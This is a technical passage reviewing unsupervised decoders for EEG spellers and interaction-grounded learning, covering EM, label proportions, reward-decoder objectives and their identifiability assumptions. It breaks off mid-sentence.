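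A single P300 is hard to pick out of the noise, so the speller repeats the round of twelve flashes, often for 15 rounds, before it chooses a character. The character the user wants determines which of these 180 flashes are targets, so there are only 36 possible ways to label them, compared with $2^{180}$ if each flash could be a target or a non-target independently of the others.

### Guessing the letters and refitting the decoder

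*A Bayesian Model for Exploiting Application Constraints to Enable Unsupervised Training* (Kindermans, Verstraeten and Schrauwen, 2012) built this constraint into a decoder that starts with random weights and never receives a labelled response. For each flash, the decoder computes a weighted sum of the response's features. The paper models these sums as normally distributed with the same variance, around $+1$ for targets and $-1$ for non-targets.

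To find the weights, they used *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. The hidden part here is the text. EM alternates between two steps. It first calculates how probable each character $c$ is under the current weights $w$:

$$p(c \mid x_1, \dots, x_n, w) \propto p(c)\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\bigl(x_i^{\top} w \mid y_i(c),\ \sigma^2\bigr)$$

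Here $x_i$ is the response to flash $i$, and $y_i(c)$ is $+1$ if that flash contained $c$ and $-1$ otherwise. Without any knowledge of the language, $p(c)$ is the same for all characters.

EM then refits the weights. Each flash gets an average label $\bar y_i$, based on the probabilities from the first step. For example, a flash that contained the wanted character with probability 0.7 gets the label $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The new weights come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights:

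$$w_{\text{new}} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^{\top}\bar y$$

The matrix $X$ contains all the responses so far, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Better weights make the character probabilities more accurate, which improves the labels for the next refit.

This can work from a random start because the stimuli are repeated. If the initial weights give targets only slightly higher numbers than non-targets, adding up 15 responses to the same row makes this difference about four times as large relative to the noise, so the correct row may already have the highest total.

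The method does much worse with fewer rounds of flashes per character. Kindermans and colleagues simulated live sessions with recordings from 22 people, starting with an untrained decoder each time. On average, the method got 93% of the characters right with 15 rounds, 86% with 10 and 61% with 5. For one person in another, harder set of recordings, it got only 9% right with 5 rounds, compared with about 3% for guessing.

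The decoder's output is close to random at first. Its accuracy then rises abruptly, and after that it seldom makes mistakes. Kindermans and colleagues call this a "eureka" transition and say that their method still needs data, though the data need not be labelled.

### How EM can settle on a wrong solution

EM improves whatever solution it starts near, so a bad start can lead to a bad decoder, such as one that gives non-targets higher numbers than targets. This reversed decoder would fit the recordings as well as the right one if there were only two rows, but it fits worse with six. The same row stands out in every round, and the reversed decoder has to treat that row as ordinary and one of the five ordinary rows as the special one.

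The likelihood of the data under the model can therefore show which decoder is reversed. Kindermans and colleagues started their decoders in pairs, one with weights $w$ and the other with $-w$, so that one in each pair would probably begin slightly above chance. They ran ten pairs and used the decoder with the highest likelihood. In the simulated sessions with 15 rounds, accuracy fell from 93% to 82% when they used only one initialisation.

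The method also tunes the penalty on the weights, and the likelihood is highest for a decoder with an infinitely strong penalty and all weights at zero, which ignores the EEG completely. Kindermans and colleagues rarely saw this happen when there was enough data, but they capped the penalty in the simulated live sessions, where the first few characters provide very little data.

### A live test with sounds

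*True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Kindermans, Schreuder and colleagues, 2014) tested the method live on ten people with an auditory speller, which produces noisier responses than a visual one. Each user sat inside a ring of six loudspeakers, each with its own tone, and silently counted how often one of the tones played. Users needed two selections to write a character, one to choose a group of six characters and another to choose a character from that group. Each user wrote three blocks of 15 characters with EM, with the decoder reset to random weights before every block, and three blocks with a decoder calibrated on 30 labelled selections.

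| Decoder | Correct selections | Correct characters |
|---|---|---|
| EM, during writing | 67% | 52% |
| EM, after rereading the whole block | 80% | 69% |
| Calibrated | 92% | 86% |

The rereading applies the final decoder to all the recordings in the block, so users can keep writing despite early errors and have many of them corrected later. Anyone reading the message would still have to wait for the corrections. A block contained as many selections as the calibration session, so the fairest comparison is between the partly readable text a block produces and the calibration session, which produces no text.

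The researchers counted a user as in control after three correct selections in a row, which happened in 27 of the 30 blocks. This is a lenient test, because random guessing would produce such a run in about one block in ten. In the other three blocks, rereading did not help either. Two of the users in those blocks said they found it hard to ignore one especially noticeable tone.

The blocks may have been too short. Kindermans and colleagues joined each person's six blocks into one long simulated session, in which EM was significantly worse than the calibrated decoder only for the first 20 selections. EM could also decode the three blocks that had failed. Near the end it did better than the calibrated decoder, but that decoder stayed fixed while users grew tired. The simulation didn't test a calibrated decoder that kept adapting.

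### Adding knowledge of the language

The equation for the character probabilities can include knowledge of the language, since $p(c)$ need not be the same for every character. In *A P300 BCI for the Masses*, Kindermans, Verschore and colleagues replaced $p(c)$ with the probability of a character given the one or two before it, estimated from 500 million characters of Wikipedia text.

Suppose the user has just written "q" and the EEG favours "x" over "u" by 3 to 1. If "u" is 100 times as likely as "x" after "q", the combined odds favour "u" by about 33 to 1. EM then labels the flashes that contained "u" as targets, so the language model also helps train the decoder. Later characters can change the probabilities of earlier ones in the same way.

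The researchers tested this on recordings from the same 22 people, who had spelled Spanish words. They reassigned the characters on the grid so that the same brain responses spelled English sentences. Accuracy improved as the language model used more of the preceding text. However, the test sentences also came from Wikipedia, and we expect less benefit for names, abbreviations or text that mixes languages.

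### Two sequences with different shares of targets

EM has to guess the text to train the decoder. Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Label Proportions in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained it without guessing any letters, using only the share of flashes that are targets.

In the standard speller, this share is always one in six, so the average response to all flashes is $\tfrac16\mu_+ + \tfrac56\mu_-$, where $\mu_+$ is the mean response to targets and $\mu_-$ the mean response to non-targets. This gives one equation with two unknowns, and a sequence of flashes with a different share of targets gives another.

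Suppose that 40% of the flashes in one sequence are targets and 10% in another, and that the average responses are 2.8 and 2.2 in some unit of voltage:

$$0.4\,\mu_+ + 0.6\,\mu_- = 2.8$$
$$0.1\,\mu_+ + 0.9\,\mu_- = 2.2$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $0.3\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-) = 0.6$, so the class means differ by 2, with $\mu_+ = 4$ and $\mu_- = 2$. The machine has found both means without knowing whether any particular flash was a target. It also can't swap the two meanings, because the shares of targets would then have to be 60% and 90%.

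The means are enough to train a linear decoder. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ and $-1$, the squared error of the decoder is

$$\sum_i (w^{\top}x_i - y_i)^2 = \sum_i \bigl((w^{\top}x_i)^2 + 1\bigr) - 2\,w^{\top}(N_+\mu_+ - N_-\mu_-)$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of targets and non-targets. The first sum contains no labels. The last term depends on them only through the class means and the class sizes, and the designer knows the sizes. In the live system, the decoder was $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the responses together, which also requires no labels.

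Hübner and colleagues redesigned the screen to get two different shares. Groups of 12 symbols flashed instead of rows and columns. The wanted character appeared in 3 of the 8 flashes in one kind of sequence and in 2 of the 18 flashes in the other. The screen had 32 usable characters and 10 "#" signs that users never selected. In the longer sequence, the "#" signs filled most of the places in each group so that every flash lit up the same number of symbols and was equally bright.

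### What the guarantee covers

Hübner and colleagues prove that the estimated class means converge to the true ones as the number of flashes grows. They describe this as the first such guarantee for an unsupervised decoder of this kind of brain response. The guarantee extends to the linear decoder built from these means but not to spelling accuracy, so a user with weak signals would still get many wrong letters, as they would with labelled training.

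The proof assumes that the responses are independent and that their distribution never changes, but neither is quite true of EEG. The flashes came every 250 milliseconds and the decoder used the 700 milliseconds after each one, so neighbouring responses overlapped. Averages can still converge when neighbouring responses are correlated, so gradual drift in the distribution is probably the more serious problem.

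The proof also assumes that targets evoke the same average response in both sequences, and likewise for non-targets. This may not hold, because the P300 tends to be weaker when targets are frequent. In the example above, suppose targets evoke a mean of only 2.5 in the sequence where they make up 40% of the flashes. The average there would be $0.4 \times 2.5 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.2$, the same as in the other sequence. The method would then find no difference between targets and non-targets, however much data it had.

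Hübner and colleagues mixed the two kinds of sequence in random order to reduce this risk. For each class in each of their 13 users, they tested whether responses differed between the two kinds. Only one of the 26 tests showed a significant difference, and the speller still worked well for that user.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how much data the method needs, which is a lot. The method divides the difference between the two averages by the difference between the shares of targets, 3 in 8 and 2 in 18, which is about 0.26. This makes any error in the difference between the averages almost four times as large. With the numbers of flashes in this speller, the method needs about ten times as many responses as labelled training to estimate the difference between the class means equally well. An unlabelled sentence of 63 characters therefore gives about as good an estimate as six labelled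 characters.

The method still worked quickly in practice because the signals were very clear. The 13 users each wrote a 63-character sentence three times, and the decoder started from scratch each time. The speller got 84.5% of the characters right overall, and 90.2% after the first seven characters, which took about three minutes. Decoding each sentence again with the final decoder left at most one error for 10 of the 13 users. The method did poorly for one person, whose responses were also the hardest to decode with labels.

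### Combining the two methods

Hübner and colleagues also ran EM on the recordings from this experiment. They measured how often each decoder scored a random target above a random non-target, where guessing would give 50%. After five characters, the decoders trained on label proportions were between 65% and 90% for every sentence. The EM decoders ranged from below 50% to almost perfect, depending on their random start. By the end of the sentence, EM was better in most cases.

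This fits with the information each method uses. Learning from label proportions gives a usable decoder early on without a random start, but it doesn't use the constraint that all the flashes for one character must be consistent with a single choice of character. EM gets most of its information from this constraint once its estimates are good enough.

*Improving zero-training brain-computer interfaces by mixing model estimators* (Verhoeven, Hübner and colleagues, 2017) aims to combine the strengths of such methods. Mixing estimates generally means giving more weight to the more precise one. For example, if two independent and unbiased estimates have variances of 4 and 1, the best average gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A decoder can therefore rely on label proportions at the start and more on EM later. But when EM has converged on a wrong solution, its estimates may look precise and still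 be far off.

*Unsupervised Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces Based on Event-Related Potentials* (Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2018) compared label proportions, EM and the mixture in a live test with twelve healthy people and a visual speller. The mixture did best and, after a short initial period, matched a standard decoder trained on the same amount of fully labelled data. Hübner and colleagues conclude that unsupervised decoding can make supervised decoding unnecessary in practice. This seems right for healthy people using a visual speller, but the experiment with sounds is a reason to be more careful about noisier signals, and neither study included patients.

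### Looking for the largest difference

*UMM* (2023), short for unsupervised mean-difference maximization, takes a simpler approach that doesn't need a decoder from earlier characters. For each candidate character, the machine divides the flashes into those that contained it and those that did not, and averages the responses in each group. It then chooses the character whose two averages differ most.

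Suppose the response to the wanted row averages 4 and the response to every other row averages 2. The wanted row then differs from the average of the other rows by 2. Any other row averages 2 while the remaining five average $(4 + 4 \times 2)/5 = 2.4$, a difference of only 0.4. The method works without being told whether targets evoke stronger or weaker responses, because only the size of the difference matters. As with EM, this would fail with only two rows, since both would give a difference of 2.

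This method tests implied labels, as the cursor grid and the PIN interface do, but with a simpler score. As Grizou and colleagues note, it uses the distance between the class means in place of a classifier's accuracy. The distance is quick to calculate and works with the standard screen, whereas label proportions require a new one. With many noisy features, though, the largest raw difference may be due to chance. The machine therefore has to measure the difference relative to the noise, for example as $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise.

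### Characters that flicker in a code

In some spellers, each character flickers in its own rapid pattern of light and dark. The visual part of the brain responds to the pattern the user is looking at, and the speller uses this response, called a *code-modulated visual evoked potential*, instead of a P300. A stretch of EEG then stands for a whole pattern, so a straightforward calibration would have to record the response to every pattern.

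An *encoding model* can avoid this. It predicts the EEG from what the screen shows, the reverse of what a decoder does. If the response to a pattern is roughly the sum of the responses to its separate flashes, one short response shape is enough to predict the EEG for every character. Without calibration, the machine can assume for each character that the user is looking at it, find the response shape that best fits the recording, and measure how much of the recording that shape explains. The right character should give the best fit, because for any other character the machine looks for the response shape at the wrong times.

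In *From full calibration to zero training for a code-modulated visual evoked potentials* (2021), Thielen, Marsman and colleagues compared an encoding model with a conventional analysis of brain responses. They reduced the training data step by step until they had a method that needed none. This speller has an advantage over the P300 versions because the designer knows the exact timing of a long series of flashes for every character. The method assumes that the responses to closely spaced flashes add up, which can only be an approximation.

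### Starting from other people's EEG

The main alternative to learning from scratch is to train a decoder on other people's recordings first, so that the new user doesn't have to calibrate it. Researchers can reduce some of the differences between people's brain responses without labels, for example by rescaling each person's recordings so that everyone's average covariance is the same. But rescaling doesn't reveal that one person's P300 comes later than another's.

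*A P300 BCI for the Masses* combines the two approaches. Kindermans and colleagues first trained a decoder for each of the other people with EM, then averaged the weights, counting some people's more than others'. The result, $\mu$, is the starting point for the new user. When EM refits the weights, it pulls them towards $\mu$ instead of towards zero:

$$w_{\text{new}} = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}(X^{\top}\bar y + \lambda\mu)$$

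Before the new user has written anything, $w$ equals $\mu$. As responses accumulate, the user's data count for more. The method also adjusts $\lambda$, so it can move away from $\mu$ quickly if the user's responses are unusual. The method needs no labels, even for the earlier users' recordings.

The researchers tested this in simulated live sessions, leaving the current user out of the average. A fixed decoder based on other people spelled better than one that started from random weights and adapted. A decoder that started from other people's weights and adapted did better than both. But when the researchers decoded the text again at the end of each session, even the decoders that started from random weights beat the fixed one. So other people's EEG helps most early in a session, and the user's own unlabelled EEG becomes more useful later.

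The test favoured a good starting point because the sessions averaged only 22 characters. All the recordings came from one database and were made with the same type of amplifier and the same speller software. A decoder trained in one laboratory may be a worse starting point for a user with different equipment.

Kindermans and colleagues (2014) describe starting from other people's data as the most effective way to shorten the initial period of random output, more effective than using language models. The pretrained EDAPT decoder still needs true labels from each new user, but a speller could use the recognised characters as labels instead. The decoder would then sometimes train on its own mistakes, although EM reduces their effect by giving uncertain characters weaker labels.

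## Learning a reward decoder and a policy together

A speller only has to choose among a few dozen characters, and its designer knows which flashes go with each one. A prosthetic arm has a harder task because it has to make the right movement for every pattern of nerve signals its user may produce, and no designer could list all the ways of matching movements to patterns. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford, Mineiro and Momennejad, 2021) sets out a way to learn such tasks from feedback of unknown meaning. The same group's follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), cites Grizou and colleagues among earlier researchers on the problem.

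In each round of learning, the machine observes a *context* $x$, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. It then chooses one of $K$ *actions*, such as naming one of the ten digits. The action $a$ earns a *latent reward* $r$, which is 1 if the action was right and 0 if it was wrong. The machine never observes this reward and receives only a *feedback vector* $y$, a list of numbers that might describe a sound, a picture or a stretch of EEG.

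A policy $\pi$ chooses an action for each context, and its *value* $V(\pi)$ is the average latent reward it earns. A *reward decoder* $\psi$ turns the feedback into an estimate of the reward, between 0 and 1. The goal is to find a policy with a high value, but the machine can't estimate a policy's value without a decoder.

Each context arrives independently of the previous action, so the setting excludes tasks that take several steps, such as moving a cursor to a target. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* that all the earlier work they know of on interaction-grounded learning is restricted to single steps in this way.

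### Searching a class of policies

Testing implied labels would be impractical for naming digits. The machine has to learn both how to group the pictures by digit and which of the ten names belongs to each group. Even if it could already group them, there would be $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ possible tasks.

Interaction-grounded learning replaces the list of tasks with a class of policies, such as all the linear classifiers that assign a digit to a picture. Each policy in this class has thousands of adjustable weights, which the machine can improve a little at a time, as in ordinary machine learning, instead of going through the policies one by one.

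The drawback is that the machine starts with less information. On the grid, the designer programs in advance which moves are correct for each target. In the digit task, the machine starts with no information about digits and has to learn what they look like from the feedback. It therefore needs far more data than the cursor task did, and experiments with digits have used 60,000 rounds.

### Why the decoded reward is not enough

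The machine can't maximise the true value of its policy, so it might try to maximise the decoded value instead:

$$V(\pi,\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\psi(y)]$$

This is the average output of the decoder when the machine follows policy $\pi$. If the decoder were fixed and accurate, maximising this average would work. But the machine also has to choose the decoder, so it can get a perfect score without learning anything useful.

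The easiest way to maximize the decoded value is to choose a decoder that outputs 1 for any feedback. Every policy then has a decoded value of 1, including one that names digits at random.

The policy and decoder can also reach a high decoded value if the decoder reverses the meaning of the feedback. If the policy always names a wrong digit and the decoder outputs 1 for the feedback that follows wrong answers, the decoded value is 1, as high as for a policy that is always right with a decoder that interprets the feedback correctly.

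### Subtracting the score of a bad policy

Xie, Langford and co-workers assume that the machine has a policy it knows to be bad, $\pi_{\text{bad}}$. Choosing actions at random will often do. The machine then looks for the policy and decoder that maximise the difference between two decoded values:

$$J(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi)$$

A decoder that always outputs 1 now scores 0, because both policies get the same decoded value. To see what happens with other decoders, we can split the decoded value of a policy into the rounds that earned a reward and those that did not:

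$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi(y)\mid r=1] + \bigl(1-V(\pi)\bigr)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi(y)\mid r=0]$$

So far this is only arithmetic. The next step needs an assumption called *full conditional independence*: once we know the reward, the feedback tells us nothing more about the context or the action. A person's reaction to a correct "3" must have the same distribution as their reaction to a correct "7", whatever the picture looked like. The two averages on the right then no longer depend on the policy. We can call them $\psi_1$ for rewarded rounds and $\psi_0$ for unrewarded ones, which gives

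$$V(\pi,\psi) = \psi_0 + V(\pi)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

The same equation holds for the bad policy, with the same $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$. Subtracting one from the other removes the first term:

$$J(\pi,\psi) = \bigl(V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\bigr)\,(\psi_1-\psi_0)$$

The machine can estimate the left side from feedback alone, but the right side contains true values it can't observe. The second factor, $\Delta_\psi = \psi_1-\psi_0$, measures the decoder's quality. It is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for a useless one and −1 for one that always decodes the feedback backwards.

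An imperfect decoder does not change which policy is best as long as $\Delta_\psi$ is positive. If a decoder outputs 1 after 80% of right answers and after 20% of wrong ones, $\Delta_\psi$ is 0.6. Differences in expected reward between policies shrink to 60% of their true size, but the policies stay in the same order. If $\Delta_\psi$ is negative, the order reverses and the worst policy gets the highest expected decoded reward.

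The equation has the same structure as the one for learning from label proportions in a speller, with two policies in place of the two sequences of flashes. The speller's designer knows the share of targets in each sequence, but here the machine knows only that the bad policy's share of right answers is low. It searches for a policy whose feedback differs as much as possible from the bad policy's.

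The machine needs some assumption about the feedback. Xie, Saran and colleagues show this with feedback that only repeats the context and the action. If the reward depends only on these two, a perfect decoder exists, since the feedback contains everything that determines the reward. But the machine already had the context and the action, so the feedback adds no information, and any rule for what counts as right fits the data equally well. Full conditional independence excludes this case, but it also excludes many realistic ones. For example, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* that users of a recommender system may react differently to items they like equally well.

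### How bad the bad policy has to be

The reversed reading can still get a positive score, because both factors in $J$ are negative when the decoder reads the feedback backwards and the policy is worse than $\pi_{\text{bad}}$. The machine picks the right reading only if that reading scores higher than the reversed one.

Take the digit task with a perfect decoder and random guessing as the bad policy. Random guesses are right one time in ten. A policy that is always right therefore scores $(1 - 0.1)\times 1 = 0.9$. A policy that is always wrong, with a reversed decoder, scores $(0 - 0.1)\times(-1) = 0.1$. The margin is smaller when there are fewer actions:

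| Number of actions | Value of random choice | Score of the right reading | Score of the reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two actions, the readings tie, and more data will not separate them. This is the label swap again. The bad policy provides the extra information needed to break the symmetry, but only if it is wrong more often than it is right. The designer could still break the tie with a different baseline. If some policy is known to be right only 20% of the time, the correct reading scores 0.8 and the reversed one 0.2.

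Random choice can also succeed too often when there are many actions. Suppose a system recommends one of ten films to a user who would enjoy six of them and dislike four. Random recommendations have a value of 0.6, so the right reading scores 0.4 and the reversed one scores 0.6. The system would learn to recommend the films the user dislikes.

The 2021 paper includes an identifiability assumption to rule such cases out. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\psi^*$ the best decoder, a simple inequality that does this is

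$$\bigl(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\bigr)\,\Delta_{\psi^*} > V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$$

The left side is the best score of the correct reading, and the right side is the highest score any reversed reading could get. Reaching that highest score would take a policy that is always wrong and a perfectly reversed decoder.

This is sufficient but not necessary, because such a policy and such a decoder may not exist. Suppose the feedback in the digit task is so noisy that even the best decoder outputs 1 after 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. The left side is then $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and the right side is 0.1, so the inequality fails. But the noise limits a reversed decoder just as much, so the reversed reading scores at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. The right reading still scores nine times as high, though the machine will need a lot of data to estimate such small scores.

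A baseline known to be good would work as well as one known to be bad. Xie, Saran and colleagues allow either in their follow-up and stress that the designer must know which it is. A policy whose value is either 0 or 1 doesn't help if nobody knows which.

### Learning from random actions

If the machine chooses its actions uniformly at random, it can use the same rounds to score every policy and decoder. After $N$ rounds, with random choice as the bad policy, an estimate of the objective is

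$$\hat J(\pi,\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(K\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i)-1\bigr)\,\psi(y_i)$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the policy would have chosen the action the machine took in round $i$. With ten actions and a deterministic policy, a round has weight 9 if the random action matched the policy's choice and −1 otherwise. Matches occur in about one round in ten, so the weights cancel out on average.

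To score well, a decoder has to output high numbers for the feedback in matching rounds and low numbers elsewhere. It can do this only if the feedback after matches differs from the rest. This is close to the test of implied labels, with "match" and "no match" in place of "correct" and "wrong". A policy that is always right matches about 100 of 1,000 random guesses, and these are exactly the rounds with a reward. A perfect decoder then gives $\hat J = 100 \times 9/1000 = 0.9$, as in the table.

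The user benefits little while the machine acts at random. E2G, the online algorithm in the 2021 paper, therefore mixes random rounds with rounds in which the machine follows the best policy it has found so far. As the policy improves, the machine can explore less often. *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Multi-armed Bandits with Side Information* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) introduced the algorithm that E2G is modelled on, which was designed for problems with observed rewards.

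The guarantee for E2G concerns its regret, here the total reward the machine misses over $T$ rounds compared with always following the best policy. Leaving out factors for the number of actions and the richness of the two classes, the bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_t)\bigr) = \tilde O\bigl(T^{2/3}\bigr)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy the machine follows in round $t$. The total keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If we ignore the constants, the machine loses about 100 rewards in the first 1,000 rounds, or 10%, and about 10,000 in the first million, or 1%.

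The exponent comes from balancing two losses. If the machine explores for $N$ rounds, it loses at most $N$ rewards. The policy it learns from those rounds typically falls short by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ per round, which adds up to about $T/\sqrt{N}$ over the remaining rounds. The two losses are equal when $N = T^{2/3}$.

Langford and Zhang's algorithm has the same dependence on $T$, even though it observes the rewards. So in this respect, not knowing what the feedback means does no harm in the long run, though it can do a lot of harm at the start. Xie, Saran and colleagues note that learning is guaranteed to go in the right direction only once there is enough data to break the symmetry. Before that, the machine may settle on the reversed reading of the feedback and do worse than random.

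The theory also assumes that the machine can find the policy and decoder with the highest score, which may be difficult in practice. $J$ is a product of two factors, so it has one peak where both are positive and a lower one where both are negative. If training starts with a slightly reversed decoder, the best way to raise $J$ by changing the policy is to make the policy worse than random, which then favours a more reversed decoder. Small improvements in $J$ therefore lead to the lower peak.

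To check whether the decoder is reversed, the machine can measure the decoded value of random guessing. In the digit task, this value is about 0.1 with a correct decoder and about 0.9 with a reversed one. If it is above 0.5, the machine should swap the decoder's outputs and learn the policy again.

### Guessing handwritten digits

Xie, Langford and co-workers tested the approach with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In each round, the machine receives a picture of a digit and classifies it as one of the ten digits. It then receives a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong. These feedback pictures vary from round to round, and the machine has no information about what either shape means.

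The policy learned this way named 82.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was 85.6% when the machine observed the rewards directly and 90.6% with supervised learning, which supplies the correct digit for every picture.

The loss from not knowing what the feedback meant was thus 3.4 points, less than the 5 points lost by replacing full labels with verdicts. Most verdicts contain little information. If the machine guesses at random for 60,000 rounds, it is right in only about 6,000, and in each of the others it can at best rule out one digit.

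The experiment was an easy test of the decoder. Handwritten zeros and ones look quite different, the simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the feedback satisfied full conditional independence by design. The task had ten actions, which left a wide margin between the correct reading of the feedback and the reversed one. The experiment supports the theory where its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about feedback from real people.

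### Why clustering first can fail

With feedback this clear, a simpler method would probably have worked too. The machine could sort the feedback pictures into two clusters, take the rarer one to mean "right", and then learn the policy with an ordinary algorithm for observed rewards. But Xie, Langford and co-workers show that such a method can't work in general, because some environments are impossible to tell apart from the feedback alone.

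The argument uses ten environments. Each has ten actions, one of which is right for each context, and the machine collects data by acting at random. The feedback is a digit from 0 to 9. In environment 0, a right action always produces 0, and a wrong action produces one of the other nine digits at random. In environment 1, a right action always produces 1, and so on up to environment 9.

Random actions are right 10% of the time, so in environment 7 the digit 7 makes up 10% of the feedback. The other nine digits split the remaining 90% equally, so each of them also makes up 10%. All ten digits are equally common in every environment, so a clustering algorithm cannot identify the environment, however much feedback it collects. Using the fact that one action in ten is right doesn't help, because every digit has that frequency.

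The algorithm must therefore choose its decoder in the same way in all ten environments. We can work out how good a given decoder $\psi$ is in environment $j$:

$$\Delta_j = \psi(j) - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i\neq j}\psi(i)$$

In the sum of the ten values, each $\psi(i)$ appears once with weight 1 and nine times with weight $-1/9$, so the sum is zero. A decoder that is useful in some of the environments must therefore be reversed in others.

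A decoder that outputs 1 only for the digit 3 is perfect in environment 3. In the other nine, 3 appears only after wrong actions, so a machine that maximizes the number of 3s will learn to be wrong every time. A decoder that interprets the digits 5 to 9 as "right" does reasonably well in five environments but leads to the worst policy in the other five.

The difference objective avoids the problem because it also uses the contexts and actions. In environment 7, the decoder that outputs 1 only for the digit 7 scores 0.9 when combined with the right policy. The decoder for the digit 3 has a quality of $-1/9$, so its best score is $0.1 \times 1/9$, or about 0.01. A fully reversed decoder, which outputs 1 for everything except 7, scores 0.1. The correct decoder scores highest because only the digit 7 consistently follows the same choice of action for the same kind of context.

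Clustering works when the most obvious division in the feedback is the one between right and wrong, but the feedback alone can't show whether it is. The ten environments do not show that clustering usually fails.

### Using independence as the goal

The difference objective relies on full conditional independence but never checks it. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, turned the assumption into the thing to optimise. If a decoder recovers the true reward, then the feedback contains no further information about the context and the action once we know the decoder's output. They therefore look for the decoder that minimises

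$$I(Y;\,X,A \mid R_\psi) - \beta\, I(X,A;\,R_\psi)$$

Here $R_\psi$ is the decoded reward, and $I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is zero if the feedback has no remaining connection with the context and the action. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, favours decoders whose output depends strongly on the context and the action, which makes the decoder less sensitive to random noise in the feedback.

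Swapping a decoder's two outputs changes neither term, so the correct decoder and the reversed one score the same on this objective. Hu and colleagues choose the one that gives random guessing a decoded value below 0.5. They still need a bad policy, but only for this last step.

On the digit task without noise, their method reached 81.6%, about the same as the 82.2% they list for E2G. Without the second term, accuracy fell to 55.7%. They report that their method clearly outperformed E2G in noisy versions of the task, where 10%, 20% or 30% of the feedback was replaced.

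In the mildest of these versions, the replacement was a handwritten "t" after a right answer and an "f" after a wrong one. Full conditional independence still holds, and a flexible decoder could in principle learn all four shapes, but their method dropped to 71.0% at 10% noise. Hu and colleagues attribute E2G's poor results to noise making the feedback after right and wrong answers too similar. This explanation fits noise that mixes up the digits better than it fits letters that are easy to tell apart. With letters, the difficulty may be that a "t" is rare, appearing in only about 600 of the 60,000 rounds.

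The results also varied widely between runs. At that noise level, the 71.0% had a spread of 16.2 points over 16 trials. Hu and colleagues suspect the variation comes from training several networks together from different starting points, and note that the 2021 paper reported the same problem.

They also tried a decoder that received the context and the action along with the feedback. It did worse in every version of the task, with 62.5% when there was no noise, compared with 81.6% for the decoder without the extra inputs. If the feedback depends only on the reward, these inputs can't help, and they let the decoder fit patterns in the contexts and actions that are unrelated to the teacher's verdict.

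## Feedback that also depends on the situation or the action

Full conditional independence requires a teacher to react to every success in the same way, and real teachers rarely do. Suppose a person in a brain scanner thinks of a digit and a machine shows its guess on a screen. The person's brain responds both to whether the guess is right and to the digit shown, so the recording after a correct 7 differs from the one after a correct 8.

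People also differ in how they give feedback. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which older users clicked on recommendations over three times as often as younger ones. It cites another in which news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time.

Some methods relax the assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action, and others by letting it depend on the context, which includes who the user is. No method can allow an arbitrary dependence on both, because the feedback could then only repeat the context and the action, as in the earlier case.

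### Feedback that reveals the action

In 2022, Xie and colleagues replaced full independence with a weaker assumption, $y \perp x \mid a, r$. Given the action and the reward, the feedback must not depend on the context. In the scanner example, the response to a correct 7 may differ from the response to a correct 8, but the response to a wrong 7 must be the same whether the person was thinking of 8 or 9.

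The original difference objective can fail under this assumption. In an example from Xie and colleagues, contexts and actions are both numbered from 1 to 10, and the right action has the same number as the context. The feedback is the action's number, plus one if the action was right, with 1 following 10. A policy that is always right produces all ten numbers equally often, as does random guessing, so the perfect policy scores 0 with every decoder.

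A policy that always chooses action 1 does better. It receives the feedback 1 in nine rounds out of ten, compared with one in ten for random guessing. With a decoder that outputs 1 only for this feedback, it scores $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, although it is right only 10% of the time. (The paper gives a score of 0.9 for a decoder that looks for the number 2, which does not follow from its own feedback rule, but the conclusion is the same.)

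### Comparing real rounds with shuffled ones

Xie and colleagues avoid this failure by treating each action separately. In the digit task, the machine would train two functions on all the rounds in which it answered "3". A predictor $f$ estimates from the picture whether "3" is right, and a decoder $\psi$ estimates this from the feedback. The two should agree, but they would also agree if both always output 0.

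The machine therefore shuffles the rounds, so that each picture comes with the feedback from another round, and looks for functions that agree on the real pairs and disagree on the shuffled ones:

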